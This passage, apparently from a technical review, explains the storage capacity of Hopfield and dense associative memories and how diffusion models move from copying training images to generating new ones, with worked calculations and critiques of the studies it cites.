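The limit of 0.138N comes from the Hebbian rule. According to Pham, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that a network with the best possible connections could store up to 2N random patterns, more than 14 times as many.

To store P patterns, each unit must compute its own value in every pattern from the values of the other units. This is a classification problem with P examples and N − 1 adjustable weights. A linear classifier can typically fit arbitrary labels on up to about twice as many random examples as it has weights, which gives the limit of 2N patterns. Each unit's problem can be solved separately only if the connection from unit i to unit j may differ from the one from j to i. The best connections are therefore generally asymmetric, so the network has no energy function of Hopfield's kind.

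At Gardner's limit, a network's stored patterns are fixed points with very small basins of attraction. The size of a basin depends on the margin, which is a unit's input multiplied by its correct value, with the unit's weights rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. A positive margin means that the unit is right when all the others are right. If a random 10% of the others are wrong, this product averages 0.8 times the margin, with a standard deviation of 0.6. One round of updates then cuts the share of wrong units from 10% to about 0.4% if every margin is 2, but raises it to about 25% if every margin is 0.5.

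Wider margins leave room for fewer patterns. By Gardner's formula, the largest number of random patterns that can all have a margin of at least κ is

P = N / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below κ. This gives 2N for a margin of 0, 0.52N for a margin of 1 and 0.20N for a margin of 2. At 0.138N, where the Hebbian network fails, the best connections could still give every unit in every pattern a margin of about 2.5. The Hebbian margins at that load have a higher average, about 2.7, but they vary with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.36% of them are negative. The Hebbian network thus fails because its margins are uneven, long before the network runs out of room.

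### Steeper energy functions

A different way to raise capacity is to change the energy. Define the overlap between a pattern and the network's state as Σ_i ξ_i x_i. It is N if the two are identical and typically about √N in size if they are unrelated. Hopfield's energy is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the squared overlaps with all the stored patterns. A dense associative memory replaces the square with a steeper function F:

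E = −Σ_μ F(Σ_i ξ_i^μ x_i)

If F(z) = zⁿ, the input to each unit is a weighted sum of the patterns, in which each pattern's weight is its overlap to the power n − 1. In a network of 100 units, the correct pattern has an overlap of 100 and an unrelated one about 10, so the correct pattern gets 10 times the weight of a typical other pattern if n is 2, and 1,000 times if n is 4.

*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* calculates the capacity by comparing signal and noise as before. The signal is about Nⁿ⁻¹, and the variance of the noise is (2n − 3)!! P Nⁿ⁻¹, where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. Keeping the chance of a wrong unit below 1% requires a signal of at least 2.33 standard deviations, so

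P < Nⁿ⁻¹ / (5.4 × (2n − 3)!!)

(The tutorial uses 2.58 standard deviations, which corresponds to an error of 0.5%.) A network of 100 units can then hold about 18 patterns if n is 2, 620 if n is 3 and 12,000 if n is 4. As with the ordinary Hopfield network, the capacity is lower by a factor of order ln N if every unit must be right. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) gives both capacities and credits them to Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield, who introduced dense memories in 2016.

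With an exponential energy, F(z) = eᶻ, the capacity is about 2^(N/2), the square root of the number of possible states. For 100 units that is about 10¹⁵ patterns, and each still has a large basin. (The version most used today takes the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and it returns in the section on diffusion models.)

Dense memories need more parameters to hold more patterns. If n is 3, every group of three units needs its own connection, so the network has about N³/6 connections, compared with N²/2 in a pairwise network. At the 1% limit, both kinds of network store about 0.37 bits per connection. In practice, a dense memory usually stores the patterns themselves, which takes NP numbers.

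### Patterns with hidden features

The capacities above hold for random patterns. Patterns that share features, such as photographs, are at first harder to store because their cross-talk does not cancel. *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) notes that capacities measured on real data partly deviate from the theory.

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, studied patterns with a simple hidden structure. They start with D features, each a random string of N values of −1 and +1, and make each pattern by mixing them:

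ξ_i = sign(Σ_k c_k f_ki)

Here f_ki is the value of feature k at unit i, and the coefficients c_k are Gaussian random numbers, with new ones drawn for each pattern. The network stores P such patterns with the ordinary Hebbian rule and never receives the features.

Patterns made from fewer features overlap more. In a network of 1,000 units, two unrelated patterns typically overlap by about 3% of the maximum. Two patterns made from the same 30 features typically overlap by about 12%, positive or negative.

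The behaviour of a very large network depends on two ratios, P/N and D/N. Negri and colleagues found three phases.

| Phase | Where it occurs | What the attractors are |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | P/N below a line that rises from 0, when D/N is near 0, to 0.138, when D/N is large | The stored patterns |
| Spin glass | Between the other two phases | States unrelated to the patterns or the features |
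| Learning | P/N above a second line, which exists only if D/N is below about 0.138 | The features |

When D/N is 0.03, the network stores patterns until it passes its capacity, which is lower than for random patterns, and then loses them all. With still more patterns, the features suddenly become attractors, although the network has never received any of them. Simulations that started from a feature and let the network run agreed well with the predicted jump.

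An average over many patterns explains why the features appear. The Hebbian connection between units i and j adds up the products of their values over all patterns. Before the signs are taken, the two values are Gaussian numbers with correlation

ρ = (1/D) Σ_k f_ki f_kj

The signs of two such numbers have an average product of (2/π) arcsin ρ, which is close to 2ρ/π when ρ is small. With many patterns, the connection therefore approaches

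J_ij ≈ (2P/πD) × (1/N) Σ_k f_ki f_kj

The part after the multiplication sign is the Hebbian connection that would store the D features directly. The factor in front is the same for all connections, so it does not affect the sign of any unit's input. For very large P, the network is therefore an ordinary Hopfield network with D stored patterns and a load of D/N instead of P/N. This is why 0.138 appears again, now as a limit on the number of features per unit. With fewer patterns, the connections contain sampling errors, which average out only if there are enough patterns.

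The features are stable, but they are hard to find without already knowing them. A network started from a random state very probably ends in a spin-glass state.

### Attractors at patterns the network never stored

Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, studied what happens when the load keeps growing after the features have become attractors. They simulated a network of 32,000 units in which each pattern combined a small number L of features, with coefficients of +1 or −1. To test a pattern, they started the network at it, let the network run until its state stopped changing, and measured the overlap between the final state and the pattern. They say a network generalises if it passes this test on new patterns made from the same features.

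As P/N grew at a fixed D/N, the stored patterns were stable at first and then became unstable, as in the earlier work. At a higher load, the features became stable. At a still higher load, the stored patterns became stable again, and at about the same point so did patterns the network had never stored. The network can hardly be storing each pattern separately at that load, since it had already failed to do so at a much lower one.

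Kalaj and colleagues explain the recovery with the spurious states of ordinary Hopfield networks, some of which are majority mixtures of three stored patterns. Once the features act as the stored patterns, a majority of three features is a mixture state. A pattern with L = 3 is such a majority, because sign(f₁ + f₂ + f₃) is the majority value and a coefficient of −1 only reverses a feature. Mixtures count as errors when the aim is to recall the stored items, but here they are valid new examples.

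With 100 features, there are 161,700 ways to choose three and 8 ways to assign their signs, which makes about 1.3 million patterns. A network that has learned the features well enough should hold almost all of these as stable states, regardless of which ones it was trained on.

Mixtures tolerate less noise than single features. A majority of three agrees with each of its features on three quarters of the units, so its overlap with each is half the maximum. Where one feature differs from the other two, the signal is ½ instead of 1, so the noise variance must be about a quarter as large. This suggests a limit near 0.138/4 ≈ 0.035 for D/N. Amit and colleagues calculated that mixtures of three become stable below a load of 0.03. Mixtures of an even number of features are unstable because the features cancel at some units, leaving no signal there.

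This adds a line to the phase diagram for each odd L. Kalaj and colleagues used the replica method to calculate the lines for mixtures of three, five and seven features, which matched the transitions in simulations well. Unseen examples become stable at a higher P/N when they mix more features or when the network has more features in total. The point at which single features become attractors hardly depends on L.

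The number of features the network can handle depends strongly on how many each pattern uses. In a network of N units with D features, L of which appear in each pattern, the noise from the other features is of order √(LD/N) relative to the signal. If L is a fixed small number, D can grow in proportion to N. If every pattern uses all the features, so that L = D, the noise is of order D/√N and D can grow only like √N. The simulations showed both kinds of growth. A network of a million units might therefore handle tens of thousands of features if each pattern uses three, but only on the order of a thousand if each pattern uses them all.

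Stability at unseen examples is not strong evidence by itself, since the identity function would pass the same test perfectly. The Hopfield network clearly differs from the identity function, because it moves away from most random states. In the theory, the mixtures are also local minima, so nearby states should fall into them. But the simulations in the main comparison started exactly at the examples, so they did not measure how much damage to an unseen example the network can repair.

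The effect does not depend on the Hebbian rule. *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (2025) used the same kind of data but set the connections by training each unit to predict its value from the others. The storage and generalisation phases were larger than in the Hebbian network, and in one region the features, the training patterns and the unseen patterns were all stable at once. The networks also stored more than 2N patterns. This does not contradict Gardner's limit, because that limit holds for random patterns and these were correlated.

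### Archetypes

A simpler kind of hidden structure is a set of archetypes that the network sees only as damaged copies. If each copy has a random 20% of its units flipped, a majority vote of nine copies is wrong at only about 2% of the units. The Hebbian rule adds the copies, so their shared part grows while the damage tends to cancel. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) reviews work in which this produces a generalisation phase, where the archetypes are attractors and the individual copies are not.

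*Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network as generalising if its attractors are closer to the archetypes than to the examples. By this definition, storing the examples too well is a drawback. The pseudo-inverse rule, an older storage method, exactly removes the interference between correlated patterns. This gives each example its own attractor, which makes it harder for the network to find the archetype. The Hebbian rule leaves the interference in place, which helps the network find the archetype but reduces its capacity and the quality of recall.

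Dense memories offer some control over this, because the power n determines how many stored patterns influence each update. Suppose one pattern has an overlap of 90% with the current state and another has 80%. If n is 2, the closer pattern gets 1.125 times the weight of the other, so many patterns affect the result. If n is 30, it gets about 30 times the weight, and the closest pattern almost entirely determines the result.

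Krotov and Hopfield found the same change in 2016 when they trained dense memories to classify handwritten digits, letting gradient descent choose the stored patterns. At low powers of the energy function, the patterns looked like features that the network combined to recognise a digit, while at high powers many looked like whole digits, or prototypes. This was an early sign that the shape of the energy function affects what a network stores as well as how much.

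*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a thesis on dense memories, makes a related distinction between two ways a student network can recover a hidden pattern from examples. If the examples closely resemble the pattern, the student can retrieve them, and they act as prototypes. If the resemblance is weak, the student has to combine faint clues from many examples, which then act as features.

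### Hierarchies of prototypes

Real categories often contain smaller ones, as clothing contains shoes and shoes contain boots. Cowsik and Sriram (2026), in *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, modelled this as a family tree of patterns. The root is a random pattern, and every pattern above the leaves has several children, each a copy of it with a fraction p of the units reversed. They calculated which patterns in the tree are local energy minima when a dense memory with power n stores only the leaves. They count it as generalisation when an ancestor, which the network never stored, is a minimum.

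Which patterns are stable depends on K, the number of branches that meet at each ancestor. One branch leads to the ancestor's parent and the other K − 1 lead to its children. In Cowsik and Sriram's example, p = ¼, n = 3 and the tree has seven generations below the root. If K is 6, only patterns at or near the leaves are stable. If K is 15, every level of the tree is stable, and if K is 60, only the root is.

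A count of votes shows why large families erase their members. With p = ¼, two siblings have an overlap of a quarter of the maximum. When the network starts at a leaf, the leaf's own vote has weight 1 and each sibling's vote has weight (¼)² = 1/16. At a unit where the leaf differs from its parent, three quarters of the siblings vote for the parent's value and one quarter for the leaf's. If K is 60, there are 58 siblings, and their net vote is 58 × ½ × 1/16 ≈ 1.8, which beats the leaf's vote of 1. The unit flips to the parent's value. If K is 15, there are 13 siblings and their net vote is only about 0.4, so the leaf survives. (More distant relatives also vote, but for K = 15 they add little.)

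A higher power n reduces the siblings' influence on the leaf. At n = 6, each sibling's weight falls to about 0.001, so even 58 siblings have almost no effect. This is why adding data at a fixed n eventually stops helping. Cowsik and Sriram found that ancestors between the root and the leaves are unstable if K is below 1/q², where q = 1 − 2p. Above that threshold, they become more stable as K increases, until interference outweighs the benefit. The best n grows like log K. If n and K increase together, the network can recover ancestors at every level of a tree whose depth grows like log N, but the number of examples it needs then grows faster than any fixed power of N.

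Cowsik and Sriram also stored black-and-white versions of images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. They started the network at a picture of an ankle boot and varied n and the number of images per class. With a high n or few images, the network stayed at the original picture. With a lower n it moved to a generic boot, then to a generic shoe, and with the lowest n to a blank image. Neither the generic boot nor the generic shoe was a stored image. This roughly matches the tree model, though the test is qualitative and follows a single starting picture.

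### How far this carries over to trained networks

Most of these results concern networks whose connections come from a formula. A trained autoencoder may divide its capacity among its examples differently. In the large Hopfield network, all the random patterns fail together because they are statistically alike and share the same connections. But the autoencoders that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on 100 digits often stored only some of them. A limit like 0.138N is unlikely to apply to trained autoencoders.

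The solvable models also have a much simpler hidden structure than photographs do. Their features are independent random strings, and their trees have the same number of branches everywhere. Real images contain objects that can move or turn, so two pictures of the same object may have few pixels in common. Cowsik and Sriram found that with more complicated datasets, such as those with spatial symmetries, the emergent memories became washed out and blurry. They suggest that more complex architectures could help.

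The replica method adds some uncertainty about where the phases begin and end. Negri and colleagues found a negative entropy in the storage phase of the random-features model, so their assumption of replica symmetry cannot be exactly right. In simulations with 2,000 units, the network also kept its patterns up to higher loads than the theory predicts, although the gap shrank in larger networks. The explanation of why features appear is more secure because it uses only an average over many patterns and no replicas, so it would still hold if the phase boundaries were corrected.

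## From copying to new images in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which power many image generators, shift from copying training images to producing new ones in much the same way as overloaded Hopfield networks. Training adds Gaussian noise of random strength to an image and adjusts the network to predict that noise. To generate an image, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it, often for a thousand steps, until the image is clean. Each output becomes the next input, as with an iterated autoencoder, but the noise level falls at each step and the network is explicitly trained to repair damaged images.

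Subtracting the predicted noise from a noisy image x gives an estimate of the clean image. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error, D(x), is the average of all clean images, weighted by their probability given x. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s² in every pixel, the vector (D(x) − x)/s² is the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Predicting the noise, predicting the clean image and estimating the score are therefore equivalent, because each result can be calculated from any other using x and s.

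### The energy of a finite training set

Suppose the training set consists of K images, ξ¹ up to ξᴷ, with N pixel values each. Noise turns each image into a Gaussian cloud, and the density of noisy images is the average of the K clouds:

p(x) = (1/K) Σ_μ (2πs²)^(−N/2) exp(−‖x − ξ^μ‖²/2s²)

Taking the logarithm, multiplying by −2s² and dropping the terms that do not depend on x gives an energy. With β = 1/(2s²), it is

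E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_μ exp(−β‖x − ξ^μ‖²)

This is the log-sum-exp energy of a dense associative memory, with the training images as the stored patterns and the noise variance as the temperature. At low temperature (large β) the nearest image dominates the sum, and at high temperature many images contribute.

*In Search of Dispersed Memories* (Ambrogioni, 2024) derives this correspondence and shows that it holds for a wide class of noise processes once the remaining noise is small. If the patterns all have the same length, expanding the square turns E into ‖x‖² − (1/β) log Σ_μ exp(2β x·ξ^μ) plus a constant, the more familiar form with overlaps in place of distances. *The Statistical Thermodynamics of Generative Diffusion Models* identifies E as a free energy, which combines the energies of a system's possible states. Here the states are the candidates for the unknown clean image, and the energy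 of each is its squared distance from x.

Following the energy downhill also gives the denoiser. Half the gradient of E is x − D(x), where

D(x) = Σ_μ w_μ ξ^μ, with w_μ proportional to exp(−β‖x − ξ^μ‖²)

and the weights sum to 1. The perfect denoiser is thus a weighted average of the training images, and applying it once is one retrieval step of the memory.

Unlike a dense memory, which keeps β fixed, a diffusion sampler raises it towards infinity as the noise falls. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step. Ambrogioni argues that these differences do not affect the result, because the random part dies out as β grows and both systems end at the same patterns. Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023), in *Memory in Plain Sight*, note that the two still differ in practice. A memory computes its energy and must settle at a fixed point, whereas a diffusion model computes only the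 arrows and stops after a set number of steps, with no guarantee that it has settled.

### Two training points again

With training points at −1 and 1, as in the earlier example of the cubic, the energy and the denoiser have simple forms:

E(x) = x² + 1 − (1/β) log(2 cosh 2βx)

D(x) = tanh(2βx)

The slope of D at 0 is 2β. If β is greater than ½, the slope exceeds 1, so 0 is a repelling fixed point and the energy has one minimum on each side of 0. These minima lie at ±0.957 for β = 1 and at ±0.9993 for β = 2. If β is ½ or less, the only minimum is at 0. The change happens at noise level s = 1, which is half the distance between the two points.

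Iterating D from 0.2 with β = 1 gives 0.380, 0.641, 0.857, 0.937, approaching 0.957. With β = ¼ it gives 0.100, 0.050, 0.025, approaching 0. The minimum at 0 is an attractor but not a training point, so it is a spurious state. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) use such merged minima to argue that diffusion models should have spurious states.

The eigenvalue test extends the rule to many images. The Jacobian of D is the covariance of the training images, weighted by w_μ and divided by s². So a blend of several images is an attractor when their weighted spread is smaller than the noise in every direction. Near a single isolated image, one weight is almost 1, so the covariance is almost zero and the image attracts very strongly.

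As the noise falls during generation, s drops below 1, the state at 0 disappears, and the sampler has to move to one side. If it is at 0.2 when s = 1 and uses the exact score with fresh noise at each step, it ends at 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), about 60%, and otherwise at −1. A memory with any fixed β above ½ would always go from 0.2 to the positive side. Ambrogioni calls the random version probabilistic recall and considers it the better response to a badly damaged input, since several stored patterns could have produced that input.

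### Why an exact fit can only copy

As the noise goes to zero, the minima of E move to the training images. A sampler that follows the exact score until the noise reaches zero therefore returns a training image, whatever noise it starts from. The exact score also minimises the denoising loss on a finite training set, so a diffusion model that generates new images cannot have reached that minimum.

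*Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye et al., 2026) proves two results about memorisation. The score of the true data distribution does not minimise the loss on a finite sample, so training pulls the network away from it. But a network can represent the exact score of the sample only if its size grows with the number of training images, while the true score allows a more compact network. Ye et al. use this difference to reduce memorisation by pruning, which removes parts of a trained network.

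Spurious minima of the exact energy can almost never produce new images at the end of generation. In the models that Pham and colleagues trained, the smallest noise level has a standard deviation of about 0.01, for pixel values that usually run from −1 to 1. Two images merge into one minimum only if the distance between them is less than twice that, 0.02. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can therefore differ by one brightness level in at most six of their 3,072 values. A blend of two visibly different photographs can be a minimum only at much higher noise, and the exact sampler leaves that minimum as the noise decreases.

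More data could in principle fill the gaps between training images until the energy is flat along the data. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated how much data this takes. They studied samplers that use the exact score and found that the path of a generated image goes through two changes. The first, which they call speciation, happens at high noise, when the path commits to a broad class of images. In the example above, this is when the state at 0 becomes unstable. The second, which they call collapse, happens later, when the path is drawn towards a single training image.

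A volume argument locates the collapse. Suppose the data are random vectors with N independent values, each with standard deviation σ. Noise spreads each training point over a region whose volume is proportional to sᴺ, while the noisy data as a whole occupy a volume proportional to (σ² + s²)^(N/2). The K regions can cover the whole only if

K^(2/N) ≥ 1 + σ²/s²

When the noise falls below this level, the regions separate and the sampler is trapped in one of them. Reaching a noise level of σ/10 without collapsing requires about 10 billion training points if N is 10, and about 10¹⁰⁰ if N is 100. With 50,000 training points and N = 3,072, the collapse already happens at s ≈ 12σ, when the noise is still much larger than the variation in the data. Photographs vary along far fewer independent directions than they have pixels, so this calculation greatly overstates the problem for them, but the number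 of images needed still grows exponentially with the number of directions. Models trained on thousands of images do generate new ones, which must be because the trained network differs from the exact score.

### Copies, duplicates and new images

Pham and colleagues measured how many training images it takes for standard networks to stop copying, in a study whose later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They used four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10, and photographs of churches reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For each collection, they trained models on 38 different numbers of images, from two to the full set, with most of the sizes in the range where copying declines. They did not add mirrored copies of the images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, because this would have made the number of training images ambiguous.

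From each model they generated four times as many images as it had been trained on, and then sorted the results by looking for near-duplicates:

- A generated image is memorised if its nearest training image is closer than a threshold.
- It is spurious if it is not memorised but another generated image is closer than a second threshold.
- It is generalised if it has no near-duplicate in either set.

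The test works because an attractor captures many starting points, so independent runs should reach it repeatedly. If the energy is flat along a family of images, two runs will almost never stop at the same place. Pham and colleagues used ordinary pixel distance to compare images from the simpler datasets. For CIFAR10 and the churches, they used LPIPS, which compares an image-recognition network's responses to the two images.

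With small training sets, nearly all the images the models produced were copies. As the sets grew, from about 2,000 to 16,000 images for CIFAR10 and from 4,000 to 32,000 for MNIST, generalised images gradually replaced the copies. Spurious samples appeared around this transition and then became rare again. They included a shirt with one sleeve, although shirts in the training set have two sleeves or none, and an aeroplane with an oversized wing. The model generated both more than once.

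At their peak, spurious samples made up about 4% of the images from the standard CIFAR10 model. This share depends on how many images one generates. If a state captures one run in 100,000, a set of 23,000 images will usually contain its image at most once, and the test will count that image as generalised. When Pham and colleagues generated eight images per training image instead of four, the peak share rose from about 4% to roughly 6%.

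The thresholds are a weaker point. Pham and colleagues set them by hand for each training-set size, by looking for a gap between two peaks in the histogram of distances and then checking some images by eye. For Fashion-MNIST the second peak was hard to see, and for one set of church models the spurious threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. A slightly altered copy of a training image counts as memorised under a loose threshold and as spurious under a strict one. Near-copies are presumably most common at the changeover, where the peak in spurious samples also occurs. The one-sleeved shirt shows that some spurious samples are new images, but the size of that peak is uncertain.

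### The shape of the landscape

If the labels reflect the energy, the three kinds of image should also differ in their basins. To measure a basin, Pham and colleagues added noise to a generated image, ran the sampler from there, and checked whether the image came back. They raised the noise until fewer than 80% of 20 noisy copies recovered. They took the distance from the image to its noisiest recoverable copy as the basin's radius, and the volume of a ball with that radius as its size. Memorised images had the largest basins, followed by spurious images, and generalised images had almost none. The basins of memorised images shrank as the training set grew, until they were close in size to those of spurious images.

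These volumes exaggerate the differences, because a ball in 3,072 dimensions with a 10% larger radius has about 10¹²⁷ times the volume. Their order is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps. We would also expect a tiny basin around a new image in a good model, because many other pictures could have produced the same noisy copy, and an accurate sampler will often return one of them.

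Pham and colleagues also measured the curvature of the energy. Around an isolated training image the energy rises steeply in every direction, whereas around a member of a continuous family it stays flat along the directions in which the image can change. They computed the singular values of a matrix of scores taken at many slightly noisy copies of an image, where values near zero indicate flat directions. For MNIST and the churches, memorised and spurious images tended to have fewer flat directions than generalised ones. At the training images, the curvature fell steadily as the training set grew. For CIFAR10, however, the curves for the three kinds of image overlapped heavily throughout the changeover.

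Pham suggests using curvature to monitor models during training, since measuring it requires only the model, not a search through millions of training images. This would be useful, but the CIFAR10 result suggests that the signal may be too weak for some datasets.

Nothing forces the Jacobian of an ordinary score network to be symmetric, so the network may not define an energy, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge. Basins and duplicates can still be identified by observing where the sampler ends up. However, interpreting the singular values as the curvature of an energy landscape requires an energy to exist.

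The duplicate test would have taken too much computation for Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, so Pham and colleagues picked some examples by hand, using prompts from the training data. One generated image matched its training image exactly and had the highest curvature. Others showed the same small changes, such as a different rug or curtain colour, across four different noise patterns, and had intermediate curvature. The images that varied most had the lowest curvature. This ordering is expected, but hand-picked examples are not enough to establish how common it is. The prompt also limits which images the model generates, so repeated images need not come from an attractor that would exist without the prompt.

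### Points on a circle

The energy landscape can be plotted when the data are two-dimensional. Pham and colleagues trained small models on points chosen at random on a circle of radius 1. With two training points, each became an energy minimum. With nine, the generated points gathered at new places where the energy was lower than at the nearby training points. With 1,000, the generated points spread along the whole circle.

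For infinitely many training points the exact energy has a formula:

E = R² + 1 − (1/β) log I₀(2βR)

R is the distance from the centre, and I₀, a Bessel function, comes from averaging the exponential over all angles. For large β the energy is close to (R − 1)². It does not depend on the angle, so the minimum is the whole circle, and all points on it attract equally. Ambrogioni describes such a curve as a memory with an internal degree of freedom, which here is the angle. A classical memory has none, since it is a single point.

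The example is attractive but is weak evidence about images, because a circle is easy to fill. Two isolated points merge once the noise exceeds half the distance between them. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, this happens at a noise level of about 0.003, which is also where the sampler stopped. The exact energy would also look almost flat at that level, so the flatness does not require any failure to fit the data. Biroli and colleagues calculate that photographs cannot fill their space in this way.

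Even the new minima with nine points are hard to interpret, because Pham gives the noise variance of the drawn landscape as 0.15 in one place and 0.00001 in another. At 0.15, the minima of two isolated points merge when the points are closer than about 0.77. Nine evenly spaced points on the circle are 0.68 apart, so neighbouring minima might merge even in the exact energy. At 0.00001, the exact energy would have nine separate minima, and any other pattern would come from the network.

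Pham and colleagues say that their theoretical argument concerns a network that learns the exact score, and that extending it to real networks is not trivial. They add that they have not shown that spurious states cause generalisation. Both cautions seem right. The correspondence with dense memories explains well how and why a diffusion model can copy, but for new images it mainly suggests what to look for.

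### What the architecture leaves out

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, start from the same exact score and ask what happens if the network cannot compute it. They derive the best denoiser under two restrictions of a convolutional network, which uses only local windows of the image and applies the same rule at every position.

The result is again a weighted average, but over patches. To estimate a pixel, the denoiser compares the noisy patch around it with every patch of the same size in every training image. It then averages the central pixels of those training patches, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance, as in the formula for D. It is a dense associative memory for patches, applied separately at each pixel. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 contain about 51 million patches, one centred on each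 pixel.

Neighbouring pixels can draw on different training images, so a model that copies every small patch perfectly can still produce a picture that no training image resembles. The one-sleeved shirt seems to be an example. Its left half is consistent with one kind of shirt and its right half with another, and no small window contains both sleeves.

Given the same starting noise, the patch theory predicted the individual images that trained convolutional networks produced, with a median r² of about 0.95 on several datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. For networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median on CIFAR10 was about 0.77. The models that Pham and colleagues trained had an attention layer, so the theory should explain them only in part. Pham considers the two accounts compatible, with patch mixing as a way to construct the new attractors. That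 is plausible, but nobody has yet checked whether the duplicated images in those experiments are patch mosaics.

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representation*, tested more directly whether a model has learned the distribution of its data or memorised its examples. They trained two networks on images from non-overlapping halves of a collection of face photographs and started both from the same noise. With few training images, each network reproduced images from its own training set. With 100,000 images each, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that were in neither training set.

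I think this experiment is the hardest to explain for any account that treats new images as failed recall. The two networks share no training images, so they cannot agree by retrieving particular ones or narrowly missing them. They must have learned something that both halves of the data have in common. Associative memories can do something similar, since a Hopfield network overloaded with structured patterns ends up storing the features they share, whichever patterns it received. The experiment therefore rules out explanations based on individual stored images, but not those based on stored shared features.

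To find out what the networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the Jacobian of the denoiser. At a given image, it keeps directions that look like ripples following the image's contours and filling its smooth regions, and shrinks the others. A network that has memorised an image shrinks every direction there, because it treats any deviation from the image as noise. The networks used such ripples even for artificial images for which other directions would have worked better, so the preference seems to come from the architecture and the training as much as from the data.

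A preference for small weights has a similar effect in a solvable case. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (Zeno and colleagues, 2025) extends the group's earlier work on smallest-weight denoisers to sampling. If the training points lie in perpendicular directions from one of them, the sampler can end at a training point or at a sum of several. With training points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network handles the two directions separately, so (1, 1) also becomes a stable endpoint. With ten perpendicular directions, there are 1,024 stable endpoints, of which 11 are training points.

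These corners are spurious states in the strict sense, and unlike the blends in the exact energy, they remain when the noise vanishes. They also combine parts of the data, so this model supports the general idea of Pham and colleagues better than the two-point example does. If the sampler reduces the noise too quickly to reach a corner, it can stop elsewhere on the surface of the box, producing more new points. In simulations, fewer samples ended close to training points as the number of training points grew. The model is limited because photographs are not perpendicular and image models are not shallow.

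### More data and longer training

Larger networks keep copying with larger training sets. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with three network widths on CIFAR10 and the churches. For the narrowest and widest networks, the table gives the training set size at which spurious samples peaked and the number of pixel values in that many images.

| Collection | Parameters | Training images at the peak | Pixel values in those images |
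|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8.9 million | 2,568 | 7.9 million |
| CIFAR10 | 35.7 million | 5,862 | 18.0 million |
| Churches | 27.4 million | 4,862 | 59.7 million |
| Churches | 109.7 million | 6,086 | 74.8 million |

Pham and colleagues interpret this as a memory capacity that grows with the network, but it grows slowly. Quadrupling the parameters moved the peak by a factor of 2.3 on CIFAR10 and only 1.25 on the church images. The number of parameters per stored pixel value also differs considerably between the two datasets, so no simple rule like 0.138N fits both.

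Training set size is also confounded with how often each image was shown. Every CIFAR10 model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 images, or 64 million image presentations in total. Each image was therefore shown about 25,000 times in a training set of 2,568 images, 11,000 times in one of 5,862, and 1,300 times in the full set of 50,000. Copying may have stopped with larger training sets because the network had reached its capacity, or because it had not trained on each image enough times to memorise it.

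In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) followed networks through training and found that a model starts to produce good images after a training time that does not depend on the number of training images, and starts to copy those images after a time that grows in proportion to that number. Between these times, the model generates good new images, and this period gets longer as the dataset grows. They saw this in standard image networks and in a solvable model where only the output layer learns.

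The solvable model explains the proportionality. Gradient descent learns some directions quickly and others slowly, as in the linear autoencoder, where the speed depends on an eigenvalue of the data. The structure that all samples share lies in fast directions. The details that distinguish the training points lie in directions whose eigenvalues shrink like 1/K, so learning them takes time proportional to K. If training stops before then, the network has not learned the details it would need to copy the training points.

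Capacity still matters, because Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying never appears, however long training lasts, once the training set exceeds a size that depends on the network. Below that size, a model that generates new images will start copying its training images if training continues long enough.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, also found that in networks with far more parameters than they need to fit the data, the time to memorisation is proportional to the size of the dataset. Very large networks can therefore generate new images if training stops early enough. Pham interprets their results as showing that larger networks may have a shorter period in which to stop. If so, the changeover might come later in wider networks either because they hold more images or because they memorise them faster.

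On this view, an image that appears several times in the training set should be memorised earlier, because the network trains on it more often. This would fit the earlier result of López Amado and colleagues, whose diffusion model memorised heavily duplicated images but not those that appeared only once.

In all of these accounts, more training images mean less copying, but the reasons differ. With an exact score, copying declines extremely slowly as images are added. With a network of limited size, there are eventually too many images to store, and when training stops early, each image has less influence on the network. The accounts differ more on training time. The theories of Biroli, Kamb, Zeno and their colleagues describe the endpoint of training, so they leave out training time, while in those of Bonnaire, Favero and their colleagues it largely determines whether a model copies. Pham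 and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and left the effect of training time on spurious states to later work.

Repeating the experiment with twice as many training steps would help to distinguish between the explanations. For the wide CIFAR10 model, the peak of spurious samples should stay near 5,862 images if the networks had reached their capacity, and move to roughly twice that number if they had only needed more training.

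## Recall and new text in language models

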